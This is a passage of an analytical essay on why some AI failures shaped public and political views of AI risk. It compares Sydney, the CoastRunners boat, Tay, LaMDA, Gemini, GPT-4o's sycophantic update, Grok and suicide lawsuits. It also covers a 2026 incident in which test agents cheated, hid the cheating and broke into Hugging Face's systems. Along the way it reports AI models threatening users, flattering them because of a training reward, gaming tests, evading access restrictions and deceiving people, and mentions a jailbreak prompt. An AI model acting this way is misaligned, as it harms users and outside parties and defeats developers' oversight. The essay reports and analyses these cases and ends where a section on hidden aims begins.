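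Slovic relied mainly on surveys rather than experiments. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on many scales, and found that two factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which included a lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The other was how new and poorly understood the hazard seemed. An accident's signal potential was related to both factors.

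Sydney fits this account well. It did little direct harm, but the technology was new, and even the executive in charge of Bing was surprised by what users got it to write. When Connor Leahy called it a warning shot, he was describing an accident with high signal potential. But the boat, which came from an equally unfamiliar technology, caused no comparable alarm. Perhaps a boat in a video game seemed too far from anything that could hurt people, or too few people had heard about it.

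In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. Their explanation centers on how many people hear about an accident, and from whom. People learn about a hazard from scientists, the news media, and friends and colleagues, any of whom can make it seem more or less serious. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new regulation or lost sales.

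This process is easy to trace for Sydney, from users' screenshots to the front page of the New York Times and a senator's letter.

Deepa Gupta's complaint, if genuine, quoted messages at least as chilling as most of those from February, but no reporter covered it at the time. A vivid threat was evidently not enough to attract attention, although few people would have known what Sydney was before Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

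The idea of social amplification is more useful for describing such cases than for predicting them. If a case becomes famous, one can say that the media amplified it, and if it does not, that they played it down, but the idea gives no way to tell in advance which will happen.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

The most obvious difference between the boat and Sydney is that Sydney seems more human. People anthropomorphize, or attribute human thoughts and feelings to things that are not human, with very little prompting. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people.

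Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to do this under three conditions:

- Something about the object brings human beings to mind.
- They want to explain and predict what it will do.
- They want company.

Later experiments supported the second condition. Waytz and colleagues reported in 2010 that people were more likely to credit gadgets with minds when a description made them sound unpredictable. They also found that the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more people saw the computers as having minds of their own.

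Sydney met the first two conditions easily. It wrote in the first person about its rules, its feelings and its love for Roose, and people could not predict what it would write next. The boat also behaved unexpectedly, but it did not use language.

A chatbot may not need to be as dramatic as Sydney to have this effect. In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of 300 American adults thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience. People who used it more often were more likely to think so. This does not prove that using it changed their minds, because people who already thought of it as a companion may have used it more.

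Believing that a chatbot has feelings is different from believing that such systems are dangerous. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested one step towards the second belief, from a judgement about one machine to a judgement about machines in general. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind on work. In the other, it followed the normal procedure for downloading software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and did the same for chatbot or human assistants in general.

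People rated chatbot assistants in general 3.93 on average after reading about the bad chatbot, compared with 2.74 after reading about the harmless one. For human assistants the averages were 3.49 and 2.67, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. This time, one bad AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but one bad human did not make them think worse of humanity. Manoli and colleagues note that Longoni and colleagues had found a similar difference in 13 experiments on mistakes in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants.

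Readers of Roose's column may therefore have changed their view of all chatbots because of one. But participants in the experiment read a story that described the chatbot's actions as deliberate. Roose's readers had no such information about Sydney, and they disagreed about whether it had any purpose at all.

### Tests of messages about AI risk

Some researchers have tested messages about AI risk directly, though with essays and talks rather than incidents. In 2022, before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to randomly chosen machine-learning researchers who had recently published conference papers. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports 28 researchers' ratings of how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

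Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*, ranked first, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, the researchers often asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people in their own field. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Researchers can like an essay without changing their minds because of it. One reader of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, so an essay about something else could have won. Another suggested repeating the study with the bylines swapped, because researchers may find an idea insightful when someone they respect proposes it, even if they would find it speculative from a stranger.

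Arguments may have more effect when people have time to discuss them. In a follow-up five or six months after interviews with 97 AI researchers about these risks, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But people can misjudge what changed their minds.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes in belief more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) The 111 AI experts in the survey rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again:

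- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field included as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future
- a summary of worries about alignment by Stuart Russell
- an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, mainly about fields other than AI
- a WIRED article about AI that avoided the subject of existential risk

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. People reacted to the vivid scenario much as they did to the WIRED article.

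This is only weak evidence that vividness fails with experts. Just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two texts would need about 165 people for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.31, the average effect on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola's collection. Aschenbrenner's scenario also differs from Roose's transcript, because it was a forecast and the transcript recorded something that had happened. One participant complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". An expert who thinks like this might take a transcript more seriously than a scenario, or might dismiss both as drama.

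Two studies cover other kinds of message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines the effect of describing AI in human terms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) concerns a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, whose organisers surveyed the audience before and after. Someone who reads a strange transcript has to work out what it is an example of, whereas a speaker giving a talk has already arranged the arguments to make a case.

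Researchers could test Sydney's effect directly by giving one random group Roose's transcript, another an account of the boat and a third an unrelated article. They would then ask separately whether companies release AI products too early and whether language models develop aims of their own, since the transcript might change answers to only one of the questions. Asking again a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

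### The boat and Roose's conversation compared

| Feature | The CoastRunners boat | Roose's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | None from the boat; the explanation involves scores and rewards | Plain sentences such as "I want to be free" |
| A named person addressed | Nobody | Roose, including remarks about his marriage |
| A known brand | OpenAI, which few people outside the field knew in 2016 | Microsoft |
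| Expertise needed | Some, to see why the failure matters outside a game | None to see that the messages are inappropriate, but some to judge their cause |
| Easy to share | A short video | Short quotations and screenshots |
| Witness | The researchers who trained the agent | A newspaper columnist |

The boat is easier to picture than Roose's conversation with Sydney, because it catches fire and rams other boats on video, while the conversation is about 10,000 words of text. So ease of picturing cannot explain why Sydney became so much better known. The conversation is more vivid by the other parts of Nisbett and Ross's definition, because it is more emotional and closer to ordinary life.

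Of the features that might make a vivid case persuasive, a named person has the most experimental support. Testimonials seem to persuade people better than neutral information, though the largest of Amos and Spears's experiments suggests the difference is modest. The results Freling and colleagues collected also suggest that a story works better when people feel the issue affects them, and a reader can easily imagine a chatbot commenting on their own marriage. But advertising testimonials are only loosely comparable to Roose's account, because they recommend a product and he was describing an experience that had disturbed him.

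Ordinary language could have helped Sydney persuade people in two ways. Concrete words might persuade people better than abstract ones, but in Blondé and Girandola's analysis, experiments that varied concreteness found smaller effects on intentions than the other experiments did. A program that writes about itself in the first person may also seem to have a mind, and research on anthropomorphism supports this second explanation better than the first. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the people Sydney impressed most, including Ben Thompson, did not think it was sentient.

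The brand may have mattered, but this is conjecture. Because the chatbot was Microsoft's, readers knew they might soon use it themselves, which should have made the story feel more relevant. But Slovic's work suggests that familiarity can also reassure people.

Sydney may have done better because people needed no expertise to understand it, but this is also conjecture. Anyone can see that a search engine should not tell a married user that he doesn't love his wife. People have to know what a reward is, and imagine a badly chosen one doing damage outside a game, to learn the intended lesson from the boat. This is a plausible reason for the boat's obscurity, but a clear explanation might remove the difficulty. An experimenter could test this by giving one to a general audience.

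Easy sharing mattered mainly because it affected how many people heard the story. This is separate from how much the story changed each person's mind:

total persuasive effect = number of people who hear of a case × average change in each person's belief

The persuasion experiments measure only the average change per reader, but a case's total effect also depends on how many people read about it. If a thousand times as many people read about Roose's conversation as about the boat, the conversation would have had a hundred times the total effect even if the boat had been ten times as convincing to each reader.

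There is good evidence that emotion helps a story spread. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman analysed nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and found that articles arousing awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to be among the paper's most emailed. Roose's account of a chatbot that left him "deeply unsettled" is an article of this kind.

A journalist's involvement helped the story reach more people, but it is less clear that it made the story more convincing. Readers had some reason to trust Roose, because he had recently praised Bing and his newspaper published the whole transcript. But he also stood to gain from a striking story, whereas OpenAI's researchers were reporting a failure of their own agent, which usually makes a witness more credible. The machine-learning researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed preferred to hear from people in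 their own field, so they may have found a newspaper columnist less persuasive than OpenAI's researchers.

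## Whether other chatbot and agent failures had the same effect

Companies and governments react to AI failures by withdrawing products, opening inquiries and sometimes passing laws, which a questionnaire cannot measure. If Sydney had its effect because so many people could use Bing Chat, failures of other popular chatbots should have had similar effects, and failures of systems still under test should have gone largely unnoticed. Several incidents before and after February 2023 provide a rough test of this.

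### Tay and LaMDA

Microsoft had already withdrawn one chatbot, Tay, which it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Users soon got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack" by users who had found a weakness its tests had missed. It had some reason to be confident before the launch, because about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China. Microsoft concluded that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. Kevin Scott defended the release of Bing Chat in much the same way seven years later.

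Like Sydney, Tay came from a famous company, wrote in ordinary language and was easy to screenshot. It embarrassed Microsoft, but there is little sign that it persuaded many people that AI systems might develop unintended aims. One likely reason is that the cause of its failure seemed obvious. Tay learned from users' messages, and some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to say. Paul Slovic's work on risk suggests that people find an accident less alarming when they think they understand it.

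In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine published conversations in which LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google said it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times and found his claims "wholly unfounded", according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. The company dismissed him on 22 July (Kantrowitz, 2022, *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*).

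The LaMDA case gives some support to the view that wide use matters. The public could not talk to the version of LaMDA that Lemoine had tested, so readers had to rely on his transcript, which he had edited and assembled from several conversations. Bing's testers could look for Sydney themselves. But LaMDA was also polite, and Lemoine was asking people to believe that a program had feelings, which is much harder to accept than that it had behaved badly.

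### Popular chatbots after Sydney

In February 2024, some users told Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) that its name was now "SupremacyAGI". It demanded that they worship it and threatened those who refused. Microsoft said people had written the prompts to bypass its safety systems, and it strengthened its filters. The threats were much like Sydney's a year earlier, but the story soon faded. The users had set out to provoke the chatbot, and a threatening Microsoft chatbot was no longer new.

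In November 2024, Google's Gemini called Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, a burden on society and told him to die. He was using it for homework about ageing adults, and the published conversation contains nothing hostile from him, so provocation cannot explain the reply. Google called the reply nonsensical, said that it broke the company's rules and promised to prevent similar ones.

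Gemini's message had most of the features that might have made Roose's conversation more persuasive than the boat. It addressed a real person in plain language, and it came from one of the best-known companies in the world. Reddy had also done much less than Roose to provoke it. The message still had a much smaller effect, which suggests that these features are not enough. Perhaps this kind of behavior was no longer novel after Sydney, or perhaps it mattered that Reddy was a student and Roose had a column in the New York Times.

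OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was less dramatic but reached far more people. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI released the update.

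The GPT-4o update is better evidence than Sydney that training on human approval can produce behaviour the developers do not want, because OpenAI published a likely cause. A similar weakness had let the robot hand win approval by only seeming to grasp an object. But the GPT-4o update mostly led to changes inside OpenAI, which said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed new instructions that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. Poland's government said it would report the company to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted the country's president. The posts did not stop the US Defense Department from announcing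 a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, though officials had probably agreed the contract before the posts appeared and may still have thought the posts important.

### Deaths and the lawsuits that followed

In March 2023, about a month after Roose's column, a Belgian woman alleged that her husband had killed himself after talking to a chatbot on the Chai app for six weeks. This was far more serious than anything users had reported about Sydney. But the app was little known, newspapers used a pseudonym for the man, and the case never became as famous as Sydney.

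Two American families later sued under their own names. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. It is hard to establish how much any one influence contributed to a suicide.

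Officials responded much more strongly than they had to Sydney. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots and children. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing the same month, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had discussed the Raines' lawsuit with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

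California's legislature was already considering rules for such products. A bill quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) described giving children unsafe companion chatbots as "a reckless social experiment". In October the governor vetoed one bill on children's use of companion chatbots but signed another requiring companies to have procedures for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. A year later, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

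The Raines blamed GPT-4o, the same product as in the withdrawn update, and part of their complaint concerned similar behaviour. They said it agreed with Adam and encouraged his dependence on it. He died two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed. The company explained its mistake after the update, whereas Adam's death led to his grieving father appearing before the Senate. A death is far worse than flattery, and a legislator did not need any theory of AI to want to prevent another death. The hearings and lawsuits were about unsafe products, as Senator Bennet's letter had been.

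### The break-in at Hugging Face

A chatbot can harm people only through what it writes, while an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks, can also harm them through actions it takes with tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Altman called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

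Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later described the episode to senators (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on their test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, and the break-in grew out of that effort.

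This was specification gaming because the agents tried to do well on a test without completing it as intended. The boat in CoastRunners also engaged in specification gaming, but only inside a video game.

The known damage was modest. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report drawing on NBC News, says that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other models, applications or software packages.

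Most of the public could not have used the system mainly responsible. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified it as a research model it had never released. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both for the test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model.

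Several of the responses named the break-in as their reason:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that Iowa's led the group. They also wanted OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that they were safe. All 15 states had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, although his administration wanted little regulation of AI.
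- Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation.
- On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".
- On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for California. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties and court orders, and that no court has yet ruled on its allegations.

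There is no comparable record of officials naming Sydney as the reason for a decision. The companies also gave up more in response this time. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident marked "an important moment for AI safety", and OpenAI (2026) announced that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess what the agents had done. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused training of its most capable models in September after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, so that decision was not a response to the Hugging Face incident alone. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training, after disclosing in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

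Hugging Face was the central example at the Senate hearing on 30 September, whereas nobody had mentioned Sydney aloud at the one in July 2023. Several of the September witnesses studied misaligned behaviour for a living. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots". When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

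The break-in had therefore helped to bring laboratory research before legislators, and METR's investigation supplied many of the facts they were discussing. The senators needed researchers to tell them what the incident was, so it would be misleading to treat the hearing as evidence that dramatic incidents influence legislators more than research does.

People still drew different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Hawley used warnings about existential risk to support his investigation (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), but at the hearing he focused on making companies pay for damage. Bonta told CBS News that talk of the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, and he blamed a company culture that put growth before safety (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the problem misalignment and said every major laboratory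 had found it.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented". In November he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. He had a commercial interest in reassuring people, because his company distributes AI models and Nvidia had agreed to buy it. But his two statements are consistent, since someone can take a break-in seriously as a security failure without concluding that AI threatens humanity.

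### Wide use or a victim?

| Incident | Date | Wide use? | Speech or action | Who was harmed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 2016 | Open to Twitter users | Speech | Groups it insulted | Microsoft withdrew it and apologised |
| LaMDA | June 2022 | No | Speech | Nobody known | Google dismissed Lemoine |
| Sydney | February 2023 | About a million testers | Speech | Users it threatened or insulted | Microsoft limited chats; a senator cited it |
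| Copilot | February 2024 | Yes | Speech | Users it threatened | Microsoft strengthened its filters |
| Gemini | November 2024 | Yes | Speech | One named student | Google promised to prevent similar replies |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Yes | Speech | Possibly users who took its advice | OpenAI withdrew it and changed its checks |
| Grok | July 2025 | Yes | Speech | Jews and others it insulted | xAI apologised; Poland and Turkey objected |
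| Suicide lawsuits | From October 2024 | Yes | Speech | Named teenagers and others, according to the suits | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing, California law, state lawsuits |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Not the main model | Action | A named company and some of its customers | Senate investigation, lawsuits, training pauses |

Wide use explains little about how governments responded. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all had huge numbers of users, but Gemini's message, Grok's posts and the GPT-4o update led mainly to fixes by the companies. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no public users. The comparison with LaMDA suggests that wide use may still help an episode persuade individuals, and wide use also raises the chance that somebody will be hurt. OpenAI's fame probably helped too, since people who had never heard of the research model had heard of ChatGPT.

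The distinction between speech and action doesn't explain the pattern either, because the chatbots in the suicide cases only wrote messages. Real harm to an identifiable victim fits better. A named target alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Gemini's message was addressed to a named student and Sydney threatened a named professor.

It may also matter whether the law recognises the injury. Parents can sue over a child's death, and a break-in may violate a computer-access law. The 15 attorneys general cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they enforce. It is much less clear what an official could have done for Roose after a chatbot told him that he did not love his wife. The law is unsettled even in the Hugging Face case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal laws usually require proof of a person's intent, a requirement that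 is difficult to apply to an autonomous system.

When an AI failure harms someone outside the company, the victim can report it. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. If California is right, most of these failures could not have had a public effect, because almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about them. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had also gone unnoticed, although it was on a public forum.

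The deaths have so far had more effect on the law than the break-in. California passed a law on companion chatbots, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one on dangerous agents. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for their agents' attacks, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At the hearing, senators from both parties worried that slowing AI development would help China. The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September was voluntary.

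Calls to slow down AI development became more prominent. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI, and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. These demands are harder to connect to Hugging Face than the lawsuits that name it are.

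Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from another, and all nine became well known. Later incidents also built on earlier ones. Bonta, for example, had discussed harm to children with OpenAI by September 2025, about ten months before the Hugging Face attack. The systems had also changed between Tay, which could post insults, and the agents of 2026, which could break into a company, so officials might have reacted more strongly to the later incident even if the victims had been equally sympathetic.

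American politics had also changed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills, since the question combined AI with data centers and voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new group of House members from both parties that plans to investigate AI failures as they happen, which could make future incidents more influential than similar past ones.

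The order of events also doesn't show what caused the push for new laws. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) appeared on the same day as news of Hawley's investigation, and its headline suggests another cause. In December the Associated Press linked growing urgency in Congress to hearings about Nvidia's chief executive and the risk of advanced chips reaching China. A senator who votes for AI rules in 2027 could be responding to Hugging Face, a teenager's death, a new data center or a chip sale.

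## Whether people were right to be persuaded

Whatever moves a senator to vote for AI rules, the incident behind the vote may or may not justify it. In Sydney's case, the answer depends on which claim a person thought the transcripts supported. Four were common in 2023:

- Developers cannot reliably predict or control what their models do.
- Companies under competition release AI products too early.
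- Language models have hidden aims of their own.
- Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.

The transcripts are much better evidence for the claims about developers and companies than for the claim about hidden aims, and they are only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

### How much evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, and a claim with a probability of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

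odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives no reason to change one's mind about the claim.

Two examples show how much the ratio matters. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

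In the first case, a reader gives even odds that Microsoft tested Bing Chat too little before launching it. She thinks the probability of threats to users in the first fortnight was 90 per cent if the testing was poor and 10 per cent if it was good, a likelihood ratio of 9. The threats therefore raise her odds of poor testing from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent.

In the second, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bing Chat had hidden aims. He thinks a chatbot with such aims would write something like the love messages to Roose with probability 0.9, and a chatbot with no aims, only continuing an emotional conversation, would do so with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. His odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, and his probability rises from 10 per cent to about 14.

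Both readers think the transcripts are just what one would expect if the claim is true, and a vivid story makes that easy to judge. To know how strongly the transcripts support the claim, they also have to estimate how likely the same messages would be if it were false. That takes some knowledge of how chatbots work, which the messages don't provide.

The starting odds matter too. If the second reader had found a ratio of 9, he would have ended at 50 per cent, well below the first reader's 90. So Connor Leahy, who already ran an AI safety company, and a sceptical columnist could have agreed about how strong the evidence in Roose's transcript was and still reached very different conclusions.

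Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of ten transcripts would take the second reader from 10 per cent to about 87, but this is legitimate only if the transcripts are independent. These all came from one product with the same training and much the same system prompt, so once a reader knows that Bing Chat could write such things, a tenth example adds very little.

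### What published transcripts say about frequency

Suppose that a chatbot turns hostile in one chat out of 100,000, and that people hold ten million chats with it:

10,000,000 chats × 1/100,000 = 100 hostile chats

If a chatbot is hostile in one chat out of 100,000, it will produce about 100 hostile transcripts in 10 million chats. If users publish all of these but almost none of the ordinary chats, the public sees a distorted sample, which is called a selection effect. A chatbot that is hostile in one chat out of 1,000 would produce as many hostile transcripts in only 100,000 chats. Someone who has read all 100 transcripts but doesn't know how many chats took place can't tell the two chatbots apart.

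Genuine transcripts prove that the behaviour exists and set a minimum for its rate. One early list of Bing Chat's worst replies grew to 11 examples. If testers had held ten million chats by then, 11 genuine cases would mean a rate of at least about one in a million. The real rate could have been thousands of times higher, because most people do not publish their conversations.

A low rate is not necessarily reassuring. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

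Such forecasts might have helped Microsoft, but only if its test queries had resembled real use. According to Mikhail Parakhin, the automated tester's messages were too polite, and most people's chats were too short, to reveal the problem.

### Prediction and control

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had worked on the self-preservation study by Perez and colleagues, compiled that list of 11 examples. He called Bing Chat blatantly and aggressively misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. He was surprised at how badly the companies had fine-tuned it, since many of its failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised the hypothesis, which he called scary, that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models.

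One critic objected that the list over-represented hostility. The critic argued that Bing Chat's most common fault was probably inventing sources, so a list of things Microsoft did not want should have consisted mostly of invented sources. The critic added that readers were most likely to misinterpret the threats. Hubinger replied that threatening customers was surely worse for Microsoft than inventing a source. The critic disagreed, because a customer who believed an invented source and lost money might sue. Hubinger answered that people could always think of a worse failure, and that he had been surprised by a kind of hostility ChatGPT hardly ever showed.

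The critic was right that the list doesn't show how common each fault was, but Hubinger's comparison with ChatGPT still holds. People had also been hunting for ChatGPT's worst replies, for longer and in much greater numbers, and they had generally had to ask it to play a villain before it threatened anyone. Because the selection effect applied to both chatbots, it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

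Some participants in the same discussion thought users had simply provoked Bing Chat. Another replied that users had triggered the behavior without instructing it to act that way, because the same messages would have got nothing similar out of ChatGPT. One tester got an annoyed reply after calling it "kiddo", which he had meant kindly.

All this supports the claim that developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do. One clear failure by a large, experienced company is enough to cast doubt on whether developers can do so reliably, and the executive in charge of Bing admitted he was surprised.

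Sydney gives less support to the claim about control. If Microsoft skipped RLHF, as Gwern Branwen suspected, then Sydney shows what can happen when a developer leaves out a known safeguard, but it is very little evidence of whether that safeguard works. Sydney is also weaker evidence about the limits of careful training to the extent that Microsoft's haste caused its behavior.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Open Philanthropy founder Holden Karnofsky asked whether the chatbot was a first sign of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no." He did not have access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles. On the "no" side, he guessed that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, and that this might be easy to fix. On the "yes" side, he wrote that companies were racing to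 build bigger systems with very little idea of what was going on inside them. He found it disturbing that nobody had clearly explained why Bing Chat behaved as it did.

His "yes" has the advantage of not depending on how anyone interprets the love messages. A reader with no technical knowledge could see that experts were still guessing about the cause. But outsiders were guessing partly because Microsoft had not told them how it trained the model, and it could have fixed that by publishing a report. Karnofsky had in mind a deeper ignorance, which would remain even if Microsoft published everything.

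### Release under competition

80,000 Hours considered Bing Chat a good example of a large company failing to test an AI product properly, and a sign that the race between AI companies was intensifying. Its article compared the launch with that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game released full of bugs in 2014.

Microsoft was still testing the chatbot with people from a waiting list, and companies run limited trials to find faults like these. This is a possible defence of Microsoft, but it would be stronger if Microsoft had known about the hostility and chosen a small trial as the safest way to study it. Parakhin's surprise suggests it did not know, and the trial was not small, since it included about a million people.

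The evidence that Microsoft released Bing Chat too early is therefore good. It is harder to show that competition was the reason. Satya Nadella's remark about making Google dance suggests a motive, and so does OpenAI's reported advice to slow down. But Microsoft also had to withdraw Tay in 2016, when no comparable race was under way, so companies can misjudge a chatbot without pressure from a rival.

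80,000 Hours did not think Bing Chat revealed much about how companies would handle truly dangerous systems. It guessed that companies have more reason to be careful as the possible harm increases, since a rude chatbot causes them some embarrassment and a lethal one could ruin them. This argument assumes that the company knows which kind of system it has. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this in its article, saying that haste would be especially worrying if people could create a dangerous system without realising it, though the author thought this unlikely. Sydney is relevant because Microsoft did not know what kind of system it had. The comparison with a buggy game is also limited, because a game's programmers can usually trace a fault to a line of code.

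### Hidden aims

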